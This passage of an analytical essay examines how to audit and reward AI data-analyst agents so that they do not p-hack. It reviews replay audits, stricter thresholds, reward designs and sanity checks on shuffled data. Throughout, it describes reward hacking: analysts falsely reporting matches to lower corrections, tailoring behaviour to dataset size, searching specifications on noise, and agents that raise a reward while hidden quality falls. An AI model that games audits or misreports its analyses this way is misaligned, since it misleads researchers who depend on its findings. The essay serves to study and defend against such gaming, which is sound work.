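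The correction also requires the analyst to select at least as strongly in the subsamples as in the full dataset. If the multiplier from the subsamples is smaller than the one for the full dataset, the correction will be too small. An analyst could learn to try many specifications on datasets of 2,000 rows and run a standard analysis on datasets of 200. Training on datasets of many sizes might make this trick harder, because a small dataset would no longer be a sign of a replay.

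Accurate reporting is the assumption most at risk. Gunsilius and colleagues call it "Trust your agent", because the copies describe their own analyses and decide whether these match the original. An analyst rewarded for a low corrected p-value would gain by falsely claiming matches on unfavourable subsamples, because those claims lower the multiplier. The matching instructions limit this by treating a missing detail as a mismatch. In the minimum-wage application, a separate agent compared the descriptions, but the comparison still relied on the descriptions being true. During training, the auditor would need to check them against the code.

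Finally, the analyst must choose the same analysis often enough for the auditor to estimate the multiplier. If the reward treated findings without an estimate as failures, the analyst would learn to be more predictable. This might curb searching, but it would also discourage unusual analyses that suit only one dataset.

### Selection and fragility

Another experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues helps show that replay and multiverse audits can give opposite verdicts on the same claim. They gave Luna 108 regressions on immigration and one of three rules for choosing among them. On the full data, all three rules led to the same specification, with p = 0.026.

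| Rule | Multiplier | Corrected p | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this specification | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this specification if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

A multiverse audit would give the three reports the same score, because the claim, the data and the alternatives are identical. Replay separates the third rule from the other two, but it barely corrects the analyst that always reports the most negative of 108 results. The results of different specifications probably rise and fall together across resamples, so when the reported one looks more favourable, the others do too. The m-value, which ranks a result among its alternatives, would be about 0.02 if the 108 results were the reference distribution, low enough to flag the report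 as extreme.

A fragile result therefore passes replay if the analyst settled on the analysis in advance. In the invented vitamin D table, an analyst that always used the specification in row 1 would have a multiplier of 1 and keep its p-value of 0.001, even though half of the specifications don't support the claim. Replay also assumes that each test is valid. If the analyst always ignored time spent outdoors, replay would not reveal the bias.

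The horoscope claim, which would do well in a multiverse audit, is the reverse case. An analyst that found it by searching would probably pick another hypothesis on subsamples where odd- and even-numbered respondents did not differ. The multiplier would then be high, unless the analyst already knew the pattern from earlier contact with the survey.

### A threshold that anticipates the search

Replay measures how one analyst selects. A developer could instead set a stricter significance threshold for every analyst, but that also gives an analyst a reason to search longer. McCloskey and Michaillat (*Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, 2020) work out how strict the threshold must be once researchers have adjusted to it.

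In their model, a researcher earns more for a significant result than for an insignificant one. The researcher collects a sample, tests it and, if the result isn't significant, collects another. The search ends with the first significant result or when a deadline arrives, for example because funding runs out. Let γ be the chance of finishing each round before the deadline, and s the chance that a single test is significant when there is no effect. The share of reported studies with a false positive is then:

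false-positive rate = s / (1 − γ × (1 − s))

With s = 0.05 and γ = 0.8, this is 0.05/0.24, or about 21%. To bring the rate down to a target α, each test must use a stricter level:

required level = α × (1 − γ) / (1 − α × γ)

For a target of 5%, the required level is 0.01/0.96, or about 0.01. McCloskey and Michaillat estimated γ at roughly 0.73 to 0.91 from the share of social-science and medical studies that researchers never completed. Their rule of thumb is to divide the significance level by five, which raises the threshold for a two-sided z-statistic from 1.96 to 2.57. The published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2024), reaches the same one-fifth rule by calibrating the model to medical science.

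That figure depends on how slowly people work. An AI analyst can finish another test in seconds, so its γ could be much closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, the required significance level is about 0.0005, and the critical value rises without limit as γ approaches 1. Luna's median multiplier of 19 in the simulated trials also suggests that dividing by five would be too lenient for similar agents. A developer could lower γ by limiting how many tests the analyst may run, and would have to recalculate the critical value if training made the analyst faster.

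The model assumes a new, independent sample for each test, while an AI analyst usually reanalyses one dataset. McCloskey and Michaillat show that their threshold still keeps false positives at or below the target when the tests are positively correlated, as alternative specifications of one claim usually are. In that case the threshold may be stricter than necessary. The same threshold also applies to an analyst that ran a single planned test. Replay would leave that analyst's p-value unchanged, but it takes hundreds of extra runs to find that no correction is needed.

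## From audit to training reward: cost, design and agents trained on known answers

Replay and multiverse audits are both ways to judge an analyst's claim without knowing whether it is true. Developers have mostly avoided this problem by training AI data analysts on tasks whose answers a program can check. No published training run appears to have used robustness across specifications as its reward. The existing runs still show what an analyst learns from a checkable reward, and they suggest how a developer could test an audit score before training on it.

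### Fisher-R1 and its simulated studies

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to test hypotheses. The agent gets a research question, a dataset and a description of the variables, and must choose the statistical method itself. It writes and runs code, then reports a p-value and whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect.

Published studies rarely come with a verified answer, so Miao and colleagues simulated data instead. A language model wrote simulation scripts for 27 statistical methods, and the researchers varied the subject, sample size and effect size to produce 8,642 tasks. Each dataset contains no effect, a medium effect, or an effect tuned to land near the significance threshold. Each script also runs the standard method for its type of data, and the resulting p-value is used as the answer key.

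Most of the reward depends on how close the agent's p-value is to the key. To compare the two, the scoring program converts each p-value to the equivalent z-score, capped at 5:

reward = 0.9 × e^(−|difference in z|) + 0.1 × (1 if the conclusions match, otherwise 0)

In one task, the agent compares the response times of two groups of web servers. A few requests take far longer than the rest, so the standard method is a rank-based test, which gives p = 0.018. A t-test, which compares averages, gives p = 0.071. The two results differ by about 0.55 on the z scale, so an agent that used the t-test would get a reward of 0.9 × e^(−0.55), or about 0.52, and nothing for its conclusion.

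An agent gains nothing from a striking result under this reward, because it loses as much reward for a z-score above the key as for one equally far below. Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of the reward because several methods may be defensible. But the key comes from a single specification, so an agent that uses a defensible method still loses reward if it gets a different p-value. The key is also the standard method's result, not the truth about the simulated world. A valid test is significant in about 5% of datasets without an effect, and on those tasks an agent earns full reward by reporting the false positive.

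The agent first learned to imitate 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Then, during reinforcement learning, it made eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Miao and colleagues tested the result on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks they built from economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. A p-value counts as close if it is within 0.5 of the answer key on the z scale.

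| Model | Easy tasks: right conclusion | Easy tasks: p-value also close | Hard tasks: right conclusion | Hard tasks: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
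| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. On the hard tasks, imitation alone raised the smaller model's stricter score from 13.2% to 14.3%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 25.2%. Part of the improvement was in basic competence, though. In one run of the smaller model on all 425 tasks, operational failures (apparently runs that never produced a usable answer) fell from 185 to 36, while errors in choosing a method fell from 50 to 29.

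Miao and colleagues don't report how often the trained agent finds an effect in datasets that contain none, the figure that matters most for p-hacking. Each task states one hypothesis, so the agent can't search for a better one, and they leave correction for multiple comparisons to future work. Fisher-R1 is good evidence that an agent can learn to match a standard analysis, but it provides little evidence of what the same agent would do when free to choose its question.

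### Rewards for experiments and for single steps

An agent can be graded against a hidden truth instead of the standard method. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 families of puzzles and simulated laboratories in which an agent runs experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer. A program checks the answer against the truth used to generate the world.

Lorup also tested whether agents could earn the reward without reasoning. He ran scripted players on 64 instances of each difficulty level and admitted a level only if an ideal reasoner succeeded at least 75% of the time, the strongest player that didn't reason from the evidence succeeded at most 25% of the time, and each known shortcut succeeded at most 35% of the time. A developer could test an audit score in the same way before using it as a reward.

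Training a 9-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts raised its success rate on the families it trained on from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it formatted its actions better. In a separate study of two laboratory families, a single reinforcement learning run raised the same model's success rate on unseen replication tasks from 22.1% to 72.1%. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the trained model scored 0.605, compared with 0.849 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had a larger token budget. Lorup removes instances that the allowed experiments can't resolve, so an agent trained in these worlds may get little practice at recognising when the data are insufficient to answer a question.

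Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, used real datasets instead. Their framework, SciDisco, contains 1,686 tasks. Each task has a hidden graph of the steps in a reference analysis and their required order. The agent earns an equal share of the reward for each step it completes and for a correct final submission.

One task asks whether the number of flu-like illnesses in one age group helps predict the total a week later. Its graph has ten steps and a submission, each worth 1/11 of the reward. In one step, the agent has to compare its main verdict with those of alternative methods. None of these rewards comes closer to a multiverse audit, but the agent earns the credit for making the comparison, even if the other methods contradict its claim. It would therefore learn to run robustness checks but not to prefer robust claims,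 and it would also have less reason to rig the checks.

Rewarding separate steps seems to help. On DataSciBench, a test of data-science workflows, a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 32.4% to 46.8% after it imitated verified analyses. Adding a single reward for each whole attempt raised the rate to 49.5%, while adding step-by-step rewards instead raised it to 56.3%. The benefit was smaller on business data, where the trained model averaged 17.8%, compared with 38.9% for a smaller specialised model.

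Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, trained a model called DataPRM to grade an agent's steps without a reference analysis. It looks for silent errors, where code runs without raising an error but gives the wrong result. For example, one agent reported that it had drawn a risk zone on a map when the zone was missing. DataPRM can run its own code to check such a statement. It scores a correct step as 1, a correctable mistake, such as a wrongly guessed column name, as 0.5, and an irrecoverable error as 0.

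Qiu and colleagues then trained an analyst on a reward that gave equal weight to the final answer and the average step score. It beat an otherwise similar analyst trained on final answers alone, scoring 78.7% on the DABench benchmark and 64.8% on TableBench. DataPRM took about 25 seconds per sample, or 3.3 seconds with parallel checking, so it is far faster to run than a multiverse audit. Other language models wrote DataPRM's training labels, which agreed with human experts on 86 of the 100 steps the researchers checked.

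However, a step grader could easily miss p-hacking, because an analyst may carry out every step correctly and then report only the best of 100 specifications.

### When agents aim for the score

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents know about a reward and try to maximise it. The agents build predictive models from tables of data. The reward gives 55% weight to performance on validation data, 15% to planning and 30% to code quality, with deductions for violations. A separate test scores the final model on hidden data, on a scale where 0 matches a simple baseline and 1 matches a reference model.

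In two probes, agents were prompted to maximise the reward. In one, the reward rose by 0.003 while hidden quality fell by 0.050, and in the other, the reward rose by 0.014 while hidden quality fell by 0.039. A developer who saw only the reward would have concluded that the agents had improved slightly.

These changes are small and came from prompts, so they show only the direction in which training might push. The quality measure also counts a missing final result as zero, so some of the drop could come from failed submissions instead of worse models. Within individual tasks, the reward still rose with hidden quality in nine cases out of ten, with an average rank correlation of about 0.30. Tsymbalov and colleagues recommend it as a guide for corrections within a task, but never as a substitute for the hidden test.

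A developer who trained on audit scores would need a similar hidden measure, built from data in which someone has added or removed the effect.

### Removing the signal and changing nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) removed the signal from datasets by shuffling every column independently, so that no variable had any real relationship with another. Their agent answers a yes-or-no question about a dataset with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). If it still answers yes after the shuffling, it is responding to something other than the data.

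They also make five changes that should not affect the answer. They add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic labels, swap the names around while keeping the correct descriptions, tell the agent beforehand that the answer is surely yes, or tell it that the answer is surely no. They run each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, for 200 runs per dataset.

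A positive conclusion must pass two checks. The Yes check requires the average answer on the real data to be significantly above 50. The Overlap check requires the distributions of answers on real and shuffled data to overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions.

Rewolinski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from BLADE, the benchmark Gu and colleagues built with expert analysts. Five datasets passed both checks, including the one on red cards in football. Five failed both, including the one on hurricane names. The remaining dataset, on Californian schools, had an average answer of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent's mild yes wasn't clearly different from its behaviour on noise. A single run could give a yes for any of the 11 datasets.

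When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or run several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. The second behavior is the same kind of search that Gunsilius and colleagues found in trials without effects.

The researchers also planted signals of known strength by replacing each outcome with a simulated one in which the other variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variance. The agent's answers became more positive as the signal grew, except in two datasets where the planted relationship ran against the direction of the question. In the red-card and mortgage datasets, the agent tended to answer yes even at 1%, so a yes there may mean only that an effect is detectable.

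A conclusion can pass both checks and still be false. Shuffling removes confounding along with any real effect, so an agent that always ignored an important confounder could answer very differently on real and shuffled data and still be wrong about the cause. The checks also test only positive conclusions. In addition, the agent may have seen these well-known datasets in training.

### Testing an audit score on planted effects

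The same technique could show whether an audit score tracks the truth. The following design is a suggestion that nobody appears to have carried out for a multiverse audit.

A developer could start with real survey data on vitamin D and depression and make three versions:

- **No effect.** The developer shuffles vitamin D levels among the respondents and leaves the other columns alone, which preserves the links between age, income and depression. Shuffling every column would destroy those links and might tell the analyst that it was being tested.
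- **A planted effect.** After the same shuffle, the developer lowers each person's depression score by a fixed amount per unit of vitamin D.
- **A hidden bias.** The developer simulates time spent outdoors, lets it raise vitamin D and lower depression, and then deletes the column. Vitamin D itself has no effect.

Several analysts, including one told to find the most striking result, would write claims about each version. The auditor would score the claims without knowing which version they came from. The developer could then pair each true claim with a false one and measure how often the true claim got the higher score. A result of 50% would mean the score was no better than guessing.

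The score would probably separate the planted effect from the shuffled data well, since most specifications should detect a reasonably large effect. It would probably fail on the hidden bias, because every specification omits time outdoors. Claims about the shuffled data could also score well if the analyst had searched many outcomes for a chance pattern, as in the horoscope example. Measuring these failures separately would show the developer which ones need another defence.

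An audit score that works on ordinary claims may stop working once analysts are rewarded for raising it. To test this, the developer could generate 64 reports per dataset and pick the highest-scoring report from groups of 1, 4, 16 and all 64. Suppose the share of true claims in the picked reports was 60% with one report to choose from, 75% with four, 70% with 16 and 62% with 64 (invented figures). The score would then help when choosing among four reports but hardly at all among 64, which would be a bad sign for using it as a training reward.

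Lorup's gate suggests a further test with scripted analysts. One script would run a sound analysis and report it plainly. Others would pad the list of specifications, argue away a damaging option or leave one out. The developer would accept the audit score only if the sound script scored well and the others scored badly. Planted effects are simpler than real ones, so a score that passed this test could still fail on real questions.

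### What the audits would cost

Gao and Xiao's audits of management papers cost a median of $56 each, and the 60 agent runs behind the immigration m-values cost about $100. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical training run with 2,000 questions and eight attempts per question, as in the training of both Fisher-R1 and SciDisco's agent.

| Design | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One audit per question | 2,000 × $56 | $112,000 |
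| A separate audit of every attempt | 2,000 × 8 × $56 | $896,000 |
| One reusable reference set per question | 2,000 × $100 | $200,000 |

The cheapest design wouldn't work if the eight attempts made different claims, because the training algorithm learns by comparing their scores. A reference set can score any number of claims about the same estimand, so it costs less than separate audits from the second attempt onwards. A claim about another outcome or population would need new specifications. If training went through the questions three times, separate audits would cost almost $2.7 million, while the reference sets would still cost $200,000. But with each repetition, the analyst could learn more about which claims a reference set scores highly.

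Delay could be as much of a problem as money. With 16 questions per update, as in Fisher-R1's training, 2,000 questions require 125 updates. If each update waited 3.2 hours, the median time for one of Gao and Xiao's audits, the waiting would total 400 hours, even with all of an update's audits running at once. All the reinforcement learning for Fisher-R1's larger model took about 36 hours. Reference sets avoid this delay because the developer can build them before training starts.

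Simulated tasks are much cheaper to score because the script that creates the data also produces the answer key. A developer could therefore train the agent on simulated tasks and use audits only to test it occasionally. Auditing one report on each of 200 real questions would cost about $11,200.

### A reward for forecasting the audit

The reward could also depend on how honestly the analyst describes its claim's robustness. This is an illustration, not a tested method. The analyst states a claim c and forecasts q, the share of specifications that will support it. The auditor then calculates the actual share, A(c), and the analyst loses the squared error:

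loss = (q − A(c))²

The claim in the invented vitamin D table has an A(c) of 0.50. An analyst that reports row 1 loses 0.16 if it forecasts 0.9 and nothing if it forecasts 0.5. A reader who sees the 0.5 forecast learns that the claim holds in only half of the defensible analyses.

Exaggeration also costs reward on average when the analyst is unsure about the audit. Let μ be the average value it expects for A(c), and let σ² be the variance of its uncertainty. Its expected loss is then:

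expected loss = (q − μ)² + σ²

The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals μ. If the analyst thinks A(c) is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, forecasting 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.09, while forecasting 0.8 gives 0.18. The analyst could also lower its loss by running more of the alternatives itself, which a developer would want it to do.

The rule doesn't make the analyst say anything useful. The analyst could make a safe claim and forecast 1, or make an absurd claim and forecast 0, and lose nothing. The σ² term makes this worse because it favours claims whose audit is easy to predict.

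A developer could reduce the problem by fixing the question and the permitted claims, then adding the audit score to the reward:

reward = A(c) − (q − A(c))²

The best forecast is still μ, because the added term doesn't depend on q. But the analyst now gains from choosing the claim that the specifications support best. It can also gain again from shaping the specifications, so the auditor has to control which ones are on the list.

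Abstentions and claims of no effect each need their own definition of support. In this example, the developer decides in advance that an association smaller than 1 point on the depression scale is too small to matter, and puts all estimates on that scale. The shares are invented.

| Permitted claim | A specification supports it if its 95% confidence interval | Larger study | Small study |
|---|---|---|---|
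| Higher vitamin D goes with fewer symptoms | lies entirely on the side of fewer symptoms | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Any association is smaller than 1 point | lies entirely between −1 and 1 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The data can't settle the question | includes zero and extends beyond −1 or 1 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(One interval in the larger study supports two claims, because it shows an association that is real but small.)

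When forecasts are accurate, the reward equals the share. In the larger study, the analyst does best by claiming an association and forecasting 0.5. In the small study, it does best by saying that the data can't settle the question, which earns 0.875. If every abstention earned the maximum instead, the analyst would learn to always abstain. The developer should also assign the datasets, or the analyst could choose tiny ones and earn easy rewards by abstaining.

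Untrained agents may be poor at such forecasts. Rewolinski and colleagues showed a supervising agent an answer and asked how many of 100 reruns, with slightly different reasonable decisions, would give a more positive one. The rank correlation between its forecasts and the actual rate was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most forecasts were between 30 and 70. Training on the squared error might improve the forecasts, but only if the audit gives a stable target.

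Gao and Xiao's repeat audits suggest that it may not. For nine of their results, the survival rates from the two audits can be compared. An analyst that forecast each original rate exactly and was scored against the repeat audit would lose 0.14 on average. One that ignored the data and always forecast 22%, the average of the nine original rates, would lose only about 0.04. With an auditor this inconsistent, the analyst would learn to give the same cautious forecast every time. The developer could average several audits, or fix the significance test and the rules for admitting options and show them to the analyst, as Lorup's worlds do with their full scoring rule.

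On planted data, the developer could avoid the noisy target by having the analyst forecast the probability that its claim is true. The squared error would then be measured against 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An analyst would lose about 0.90 each time it reported a chance pattern with 95% confidence, however many specifications supported the claim.
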